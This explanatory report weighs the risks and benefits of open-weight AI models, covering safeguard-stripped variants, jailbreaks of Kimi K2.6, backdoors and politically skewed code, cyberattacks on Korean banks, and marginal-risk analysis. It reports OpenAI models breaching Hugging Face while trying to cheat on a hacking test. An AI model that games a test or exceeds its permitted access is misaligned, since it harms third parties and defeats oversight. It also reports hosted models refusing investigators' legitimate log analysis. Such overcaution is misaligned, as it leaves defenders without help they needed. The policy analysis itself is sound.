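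Meta has described part of its testing of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Meta released the model on 10 August 2026, its first open-weight release since Llama 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta says on the model's download page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, that Glimmer is too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under the company's safety framework. It assessed the model anyway and rated its risk as moderate or lower in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

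Meta used benchmarks to test chemistry and biology. The full table, which NVIDIA reproduces, covers six tests and gives one set of scores for Glimmer, with none for a modified version. Kimi K3, whose weights had been public for only two weeks, did better on all six. Meta included K3 "for context", but the comparison again shows how quickly another company's release can make a new model look less significant.

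Meta inferred the other two ratings from those of Muse Spark 1.0, a generally stronger model, rather than from separate tests of Glimmer. This is a sensible shortcut for comparing two models as their developer supplies them. It is less convincing for an open-weight release, because the public can retrain Glimmer but could not retrain Spark, whose weights Meta had not published. The shortcut will also be harder to use for Meta's next planned release. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that the company intends to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its flagship when Glimmer came out.

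Outsiders can test published models, as FAR.AI did with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They can then use the results to warn users and inform later releases, but the developer can't undo the release of the model they tested.

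## What happens after the weights are published

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and in that sense an open-weight release is irreversible. The developer can delete its download page and ask other sites to do the same, which makes the model harder to find. But copies on other people's disks keep working, and their owners can share them.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for everyone who used the service. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If someone found a similar fault in that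 model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but users would not have to switch to it.

Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run themselves, so if all the companies that host it agreed to stop, most users would lose access, although the weights would still be in circulation. People can run a small model on a laptop without relying on a hosting company.

### Counting downloads and use

Hugging Face hosts nearly 3 million public models, according to *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The article cites Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads, more than American ones.

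Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because they count requests for files. A company's servers may fetch the same files every time they start, which inflates the count. One download can also serve a huge number of people. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the company's support assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. A second model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

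Derivatives, the modified versions that people republish, are also hard to count. Qwen has more than 100,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to an account of *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Such counts include experiments that nobody else ever ran and miss modified versions that companies keep private.

Services that pass requests to many models can measure use more directly, because they charge by the token. OpenRouter, an American company, is the usual source, though the results depend a lot on whose customers are counted. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) describes OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, and *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives a later figure for requests from the United States.

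| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, spring 2026 | 41% for Chinese models | 龙 |
| OpenRouter tokens worldwide, 2025 | Chinese open models averaged 13% a week and reached nearly 30% | Shah |
| OpenRouter token requests from the US, August 2026 | 60% for open-weight models, most of them Chinese | Uren |
| Requests on Vercel, a cloud platform, June 2026 | Nearly a third for open models | 龙 |

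These figures don't form a trend, because they measure different things in different countries. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so they probably use open-weight models more than other companies do. But OpenRouter has no record of models that people run on their own machines. Uren quotes a congressional warning that spending data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter's data could therefore overstate or understate the use of open-weight models, and nobody knows which error is larger.

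The warning comes from a report that two US House committees released on 20 November 2026. The committees began investigating in April by sending letters to companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track.

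The main reason is that a company doesn't need a contract to use a model it can download. Bot Mutiny, which read about 20 of the report's 50 pages, says that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. That left no invoices to count. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and put to real use 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost it at least $5,000 to run. The committees could learn this only by asking. They call the three companies illustrative, so their findings can't show how many other American firms do the same.

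### Altered models in circulation

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for one term used for models that no longer refuse requests. This count is rough, because the search can count several file formats of one model separately and finds only models whose uploaders used the term. If the total is about right, these models make up less than 0.3% of all models on the site, though many of the others aren't chat models.

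The law firm Akerman cites the creator of one program for altering models, who reports more than 3,500 variants with 13 million downloads in total. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per variant, though a few popular variants may account for most of the total. The creator has an interest in reporting a high number. Many of these variants may also be among the 8,000, so adding the two counts could include some variants twice. In a test that the Financial Times and the research group Alice published in May 2026, altered versions of Meta's and Google's models answered dangerous requests that the originals had refused.

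Peter Garraghan of Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an altered version of this kind. This can't be true of all 3 million models, but it may well be true of the popular chat models, which matter most here.

These counts don't measure harm. People may want a model without refusals because they write crime fiction, test security software or are tired of false refusals. But the counts do show that someone who wants such a model doesn't have to alter one themselves. A misuser may only need to find a copy that somebody else has altered, and the cost estimates for tampering apply only to the first person who does it.

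### Harm, attempts and demonstrations

In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into the systems of several South Korean banks and other financial firms. Seven firms reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The leaked data included names, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits. The country's financial regulator saw no sign that the data could be used directly for payments, but it warned of fraudulent calls and messages, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*.

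The American security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's open-weight model V4.1-Flash to run an automated program for finding and testing weak points in networks. According to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

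The harm is confirmed, but it's much less clear that open weights made it possible. The attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a proxy or reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. If the reseller was passing requests on to DeepSeek's own service, the attack didn't depend on the weights being published. If it was running a downloaded copy, the attack did depend on publication, but the attacker still didn't need to alter the model. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reports that the automated program can also work with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those models might have refused more of the work.

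In the foreword to the House report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee describe the case as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. The case supports a narrower warning, that an attacker can get useful help from such a model when someone else hosts it. It isn't evidence about what people do with private copies.

Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected and blocked other break-in attempts in the same wave, according to The Straits Times. The security firm Deepwatch attributes a separate campaign from July 2026, with high confidence, to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. Their attacks on government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan included intrusions, but Deepwatch reports only scouting and phishing preparations against US government bodies. The operators used DeepSeek's V4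 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Both this campaign and the South Korean attacks combined an open-weight model with a product from a closed-model company, so neither case shows what the open model contributed by itself.

Laboratory demonstrations are more dramatic but are weaker evidence of actual harm. Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 over a week, and the model then produced information on terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot AI and received no reply. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites an assessment in which refusal rates for Z.ai's newest open-weight model fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. That is much more than the tens of dollars Casper and colleagues suggest for some fine-tuning, but still little for a criminal group. Both demonstrations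 show that someone intent on misuse could get past the refusals, but not that any such person has, or that the resulting instructions would work.

The most firmly established misuse of open weights involves image generators rather than chatbots. Casper and colleagues cite findings, including some from the Internet Watch Foundation, that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These images are themselves illegal, and investigators can find them online. A chatbot's answer usually contributes to harm only if somebody acts on it, and the conversation may never leave the user's computer. The misuse of image models is therefore good evidence that people will modify published weights to do serious harm, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm modified chatbots cause.

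### Why the record is thin

Companies that run hosted services can publish reports of the misuse they find in their logs, but nobody keeps such logs for a model on a private computer. A victim can show a fraudulent email to the police, but the email doesn't reveal whether a model wrote it, or which one.

Investigators learned so much about the South Korean attacks because the attacker was careless. According to The Paypers, the attacker had left folders containing session histories and configuration files open to the internet. Without these files, researchers would have known far less about the models involved, though the banks' losses would have been the same. Traces of the program on a server don't identify the person who ran it. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, warned in The Korea Times against assuming that China was behind the attacks just because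 the program is in Chinese.

Known cases therefore come mostly from hosted products and careless attackers, so comparing the number of misuse reports about open and closed models will probably make the open ones look safer than they are. But the missing records don't prove that there is a lot of hidden harm. Victims can report break-ins and frauds even when nobody knows which tools the criminals used, so an enormous increase would be hard to miss. A modest increase could easily go unnoticed or be blamed on something else.

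### Tampered copies and hidden behaviour

Downloaded models can also harm the people who use them. Several people may fine-tune and republish a model, often in different countries, before a company installs it. Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A company that tests the model without the trigger will see nothing wrong. If it does find a problem, it may not be able to tell who was responsible.

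The original developer could also add hidden behaviour. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in July 2026 that US officials were checking Chinese models for backdoors, which shows that they were concerned but not that they found any. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. Bot Mutiny describes similar research in the House report, in which code quality fell when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A developer could have done this deliberately, but it could also be a side effect of political training, since training on one narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on others. The code is equally bad for the company that installs it in either case.

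The House report says that ordinary evaluations may not detect such differences. Uren finds this part of the report vague and replies that the same is true of any AI system. He is right that evaluations can miss hidden behaviour in any model, but a model's origin still matters if some developers have more reason to add hidden behaviour, or answer to a government that might demand it.

Attackers can also tamper with the software around the weights instead of the weights themselves. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers linked to North Korea poisoned 131 trusted software packages for building AI systems. A company could download a sound model and still be compromised by the software used to run it.

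### Tracing a model to its source

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single weight will almost certainly produce a completely different fingerprint. DoorDash told the House committees that it validates model files this way, allows only secure file formats and treats a model's outputs as untrusted.

A hash helps only if the user gets the correct fingerprint from a trustworthy place. A digital signature solves this problem because the developer signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it. Together, the hash and signature can prove that a file is exactly what the developer published, but not that it is safe. They also can't verify a model that somebody has fine-tuned, even for an innocent purpose, because the modified file has a new fingerprint and whoever made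 it may not sign it.

Watermarks are an attempt to trace a model through the text it writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two groups at each step, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. A reader won't notice, but someone with the key can count how many tokens fall in the favoured group:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

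$T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $g$ is the number from the favoured group, and $\gamma$ is the share expected from that group by chance. With 200 tokens and $\gamma = 0.5$, ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured tokens. If a text contains 140, $z$ is about 5.7, and the probability of getting that many by chance is below one in ten million.

Watermarking works well on a hosted service. On a private computer, the user controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out. Developers can try to train the pattern into the weights, but further fine-tuning may weaken it. Rewriting the text may also remove the watermark. Watermarks are therefore more likely to identify text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin.

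Investigators can also try to work out which model another was built from. Rakuten, a Japanese company, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as the country's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files then showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could edit those files. Comparing the models' weights is a stronger test, because a lightly fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of the original, while two models trained separately from random starting points don't have this similarity.

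That test requires both sets of weights, and companies often keep the modified version private. Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Comparing weights also won't reveal that a developer trained a new model on an older one's answers, because the new model may behave like the old one without sharing any of its weights.

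Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees want a provenance standard and an inventory of the AI components in a product. An inventory would help honest companies most. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and a company can't begin that work until it knows the model is there.

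### What hosting platforms take down

A hosting platform can delete a model's page, close the uploader's account or make people apply for access. These measures restrict downloads only from that site, but they can matter a lot when most people look for models in one place.

Hugging Face evidently doesn't remove models just because they never refuse requests, since CBS News found more than 8,000 such models through an ordinary search. GitHub, which hosts code, takes a similar position on software for altering models. According to Akerman, it permits code that people could misuse if the code has educational value and a net benefit for the security community. This argument is stronger for code that researchers can study than for a finished model that anyone can run, although security researchers have uses for both. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to investigate the attack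 on its servers.

A platform would find a stricter rule difficult to enforce. People can find altered models today by searching for the usual label, because uploaders want the models to be found. If Hugging Face began deleting everything under that label, uploaders could choose another name, and the platform would have to test models to know which ones still refuse. With nearly 3 million models on the site, it would probably have to limit testing to the most popular ones.

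## Marginal risk and the balance between attackers and defenders

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. If a criminal gets only information from a chatbot that a web search would have turned up, the chatbot's marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answer looks alarming. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing misuse based on this comparison.

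Researchers who disagree about the risks of open-weight models may be talking past each other. One study might show that an open-weight model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, critics might reply that the same information is on the internet, and both can be right. Stanford HAI, a research institute, calls one MIT study a cautionary tale because the study did not compare open models with closed models or web search.

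### Six steps and two test cases

The method has six steps, and Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
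| 2. Existing risk | Attackers have used automated tools for years | Photo editors and face-swapping software already made such images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful use of an open model | Documented harm, and non-experts can now depict a specific person |
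| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Hard, because the models run on phones and laptops |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Misuse of models already released will continue |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. Their assessment of software flaws is now out of date. The attacker behind the 2026 break-ins at South Korean banks used a DeepSeek model to look for weak points, and no comparable case was known in 2024. The last step of the Kapoor analysis is still useful because it shows which assumptions need rechecking. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep having better tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

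They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They note that an incomplete study may still be correct. A lack of evidence for marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is small, although someone who wants to publish a model may be tempted to read it that way. The 25 authors include people from Meta and Hugging Face, which both have an interest in open release, but critics of open release can use the same steps.

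The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It covers only the kinds of deliberate misuse that people have already thought of, and it does not weigh risks against benefits.

### How small additions accumulate

In an invented example, 2.0% of attempts at some cybercrime succeed with existing tools and 2.6% succeed with a new open-weight model. The release adds 0.6 percentage points to the success rate, or six successes per thousand attempts.

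This leaves out people who would not have tried without the model. If $N_0$ and $p_0$ are the number of attempts and the success rate before the release, and $N_1$ and $p_1$ are the same figures afterwards, then

$$\text{extra successes} = N_1 p_1 - N_0 p_0$$

If the model also raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500, successes rise from 20 to 39. The release then adds 19 successes instead of six, and most of the increase comes from new attackers.

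Now suppose that ten developers publish one model each, and each model adds another 0.6 points.

| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Increase relative to the rate before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | 2.6% | 30% |
| Fifth | 4.4% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Tenth | 7.4% | 8.0% | 8% |

The success rate has quadrupled through a series of small increases. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem when they compared gpt-oss with other open models. A developer can make a late release look safer than an early one by reporting the relative increase.

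One reply is that the additions accumulate only if each model is more useful to attackers than the last. If all ten are equally capable, the first adds 0.6 points and the other nine add almost nothing. Defences may also improve. If defenders cut the success rate by 0.4 points between each release and the next, the rate after the tenth release is 4.4% instead of 8.0%. Closed models might also have raised the rate anyway. If they would have brought it to 5.0% on their own, the open releases account for only three of the six added points.

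These replies reduce the total, but they don't justify comparing each model only with its newest rival. A developer could measure from a fixed date, or apply an absolute limit as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Kapoor and colleagues allow analysts to use baselines other than the present situation. The objection is therefore stronger against how some developers use marginal risk than against the method itself.

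### Would someone else have published it?

Supporters of open weights often argue that bad people will get such models regardless, as the August 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it. If so, withholding a model prevents little harm.

The argument depends partly on timing. A rival might have published an equally capable model three months later. In the invented example, with 1,000 attempts a month, the earlier release would then cause six extra successes a month for three months, or 18 in all. The total would be far higher if nobody else ever published such a model. Developers also influence one another. If each of them publishes because it expects the others to, their expectations come true, even though any of them could have waited.

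People often cite measurements of the gap between open and closed models to support this argument. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests of general ability, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

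The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of this kind than short tasks.

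AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put GLM-5.3's gap in cyber ability at 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so these results don't establish a trend.

When closed models improve quickly, open models can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on another general index, where GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

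Neither Epoch AI's figure nor AISI's shows that somebody else would have published a particular model. The relevant comparison for that is with the next-best open model. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 146.6 two weeks later. The difference is well within the margin of error, so on general ability the argument was good for either company at that moment. It would be weaker for a developer about to publish a model far ahead of every other open model.

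The figures also don't measure harm or intent, and AISI says its results can't be extended beyond hacking. The figures are more useful for estimating how much warning defenders get. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to prepare before criminals can download a similar model without the external safeguards.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the clearest test of marginal risk compared people who had chatbots with people who had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before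 they were assigned to groups, in how to use chatbots.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use the internet without chatbots. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with chatbots did (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), so chatbots made no detectable difference.

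Because there were so few successes, the result is statistically compatible with anything from chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues therefore combined data from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so this estimate doesn't establish a benefit either.

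Other results suggest modest help. 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More people in the chatbot group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

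The trial used closed models, but the companies had switched off the filters that normally check for dangerous requests. In that respect, the participants were much like someone running a downloaded model. Open models have since caught up with that generation, at least in general ability. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of mid-2025.

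The trial is therefore informative about open models from early 2026 but much less so about later ones. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may have become better at using them. The results also don't apply to trained biologists, who would face different obstacles. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

Even a much larger trial could miss increases as small as those in the invented example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.6% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each group, so a developer can't expect such a trial to show whether its own release added 0.6 points.

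### What people gain from open weights

Outside researchers need the weights for many kinds of safety work. With them, they can examine and alter a model's internal processing, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company may change or retire a hosted one. Some of AISI's research depends on open weights, and FAR.AI had to modify models directly to measure the safety gap. But Kapoor and colleagues note that tracing a model's biases to their source also requires the training data, which few developers publish.

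Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. It also doesn't have to worry that the supplier will withdraw the model or change how it behaves.

Open models can be much cheaper too. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so a company running the weights itself might pay more or less. Low prices also help attackers, who can afford more attempts.

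The evidence on competition is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among products built on them, because the companies building those products depend less on any one developer. They don't expect open weights to weaken the few firms that dominate computing hardware.

Open weights matter more in countries that can't train large models themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, an organisation can still download a small model and adapt it to the local language and laws.

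Gomes also argues that restricting open models would push people towards unsupervised suppliers and private systems. He points to the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of AI processors out of the United States, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions on AI, but neither involves a restriction on open weights. Even if some people evade restrictions, the restrictions may still stop those with less money or determination than a smuggling ring.

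Critics of open release accept many of these benefits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The dispute is mainly about the most capable models and whether defenders gain as much from them as attackers do.

### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

The best-known example of an open model helping a defender comes from July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in by an autonomous AI system that reached some internal datasets and credentials. Software that uses language models to sort security alerts helped detect it. The company then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

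Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading closed models through their hosted services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours, which it estimates would usually have taken days. This kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company's systems during the analysis.

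The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's closed models, which were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun using open models to investigate when the two companies made contact.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. He has an interest in this conclusion because his company's business depends on open models, but the refusals did happen. The official disclosure is more restrained. It says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a model of their own ready before an incident.

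Closed-model companies could fix part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news report, OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding exploits. That would help only a company that registers before a break-in, and it wouldn't keep stolen credentials off someone else's servers.

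The case is also narrower than some accounts suggest. GLM-5.2 helped to analyse the attack after the intruder had already moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face had the hardware and specialists to run a large model at short notice, which most victims of cyberattacks don't have.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Delangue and the technology companies that signed an open letter in July 2026 argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules are, so defenders need equally capable models. Delangue adds that open release is the fastest way to get such models to everyone, including small organisations.

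Software security offers some evidence that AI helps defenders. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in February 2026, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

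But the Firefox work used Opus 4.6, a closed model, so it shows that AI can help defenders without showing that they need open weights. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes its later progress to better models and to its own improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms. An organisation without specialists to develop such methods would probably gain less from the same model.

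An open model has also made Firefox's users easier to attack. Mozilla's security fixes become public before the finished update reaches users, and a fix reveals where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working exploits in that interval. The model produced exploits for six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. This was a research demonstration and doesn't show that criminals have done the same.

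The balance in cybersecurity depends heavily on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a fix becomes public on Monday, an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, and users receive the update on Friday. Those users are exposed for two days, while a hospital that takes three months to update is exposed for nearly all of that time. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly says in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A powerful open model may therefore help a browser maker while harming a hospital.

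Z.ai gave defenders a head start with GLM-5.3 by publishing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security companies. Two weeks may be enough to fix a browser, but it's unlikely to help an organisation that needs months to update its systems.

Researchers could settle much of the cyber dispute by measuring how soon after major open releases attackers have working exploits, how many systems are still unprotected by then and which organisations suffer the losses. If attacks on slow-moving organisations rose after such releases while well-equipped companies became safer, both sides would be partly right. Researchers could also measure how often approved access to closed models fails to meet defenders' needs, because open weights add less to defence if such access works well.

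Amodei thinks biology could favour attackers much more strongly. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply covid vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines about a year after the outbreak began, so "years" fits the whole vaccination effort better than the scientific work. The example still supports him, because a defender has to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, and AI can speed up only some of that work.

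A post on Astral Codex Ten argues for less worry because there would be some warning. According to the post, AI will make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and governments will react strongly to the first small attack. The best objection, which the post itself raises, is that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there may be no small attack in time. Most biological attacks by individuals and groups have killed nobody, but that is limited reassurance because the concern is about one exceptional attack.

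Repeating the novice trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as beginners, would test whether attackers gain the ability Amodei fears. His claim about defense depends on how quickly health authorities could detect a new disease and supply enough vaccines or treatments, which no chatbot test can measure.

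## Legal responsibility for released and modified models

Suppose a company in Singapore publishes the weights of a chat model. A Spanish software firm fine-tunes it on pharmacy documents, accidentally making it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and publishes the new version on a model-sharing site. A pharmacy chain builds a public chatbot on that version without adding a filter. A customer asks the chatbot how to sedate his flatmate without her noticing. The original model would have refused, but this one answers, and the flatmate ends up in hospital.

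The customer has committed a crime whichever model he used. The developer, the modifier, the host and the deployer (the company that puts the model to use, here the pharmacy chain) may also face fines or lawsuits. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required test even if nobody was hurt, and a court can order a company to compensate the flatmate. Laws written for AI mostly deal with regulatory penalties, so a company can comply with all of them and still lose a lawsuit.

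Several of these laws depend on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that training takes. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. If the Singaporean model has 1 trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, $C$ is about $2.2 \times 10^{26}$. The Spanish firm's fine-tuning on 200 million tokens adds about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$.

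### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms, and PPC Land (2025) reproduces the full text. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train it.

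Uploading a model for public download counts as putting it on the market. The provider is the company that uploads its own model, not the site that stores the file. The Singaporean company in the example is therefore a provider even though it has no office in Europe. For a collaborative project such as OpenAssistant, the provider would usually be the coordinator. Volunteers might object that the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

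A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU. Whoever then builds the model into a product there becomes the provider. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products that contain those models, so the exclusion may not be clear enough under the guidelines.

### What an open licence removes

Providers have four basic duties under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

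A provider that releases a model as free and open-source is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, the provider must make the weights, architecture and instructions for use public, and the licence must let people obtain, use, change and redistribute the model freely.

| Licence term | Compatible with the exemption? | Example |
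|---|---|---|
| Free use, including commercial use | Yes | Apache 2.0, used for Qwen 3 and gpt-oss |
| Non-commercial use only | No | StableVicuna |
| Separate licence above a certain number of users | No | Llama 4, above 700 million monthly users |
| Bans on seriously dangerous uses | Yes, if proportionate and non-discriminatory | Some of the forbidden uses in Meta's policy |

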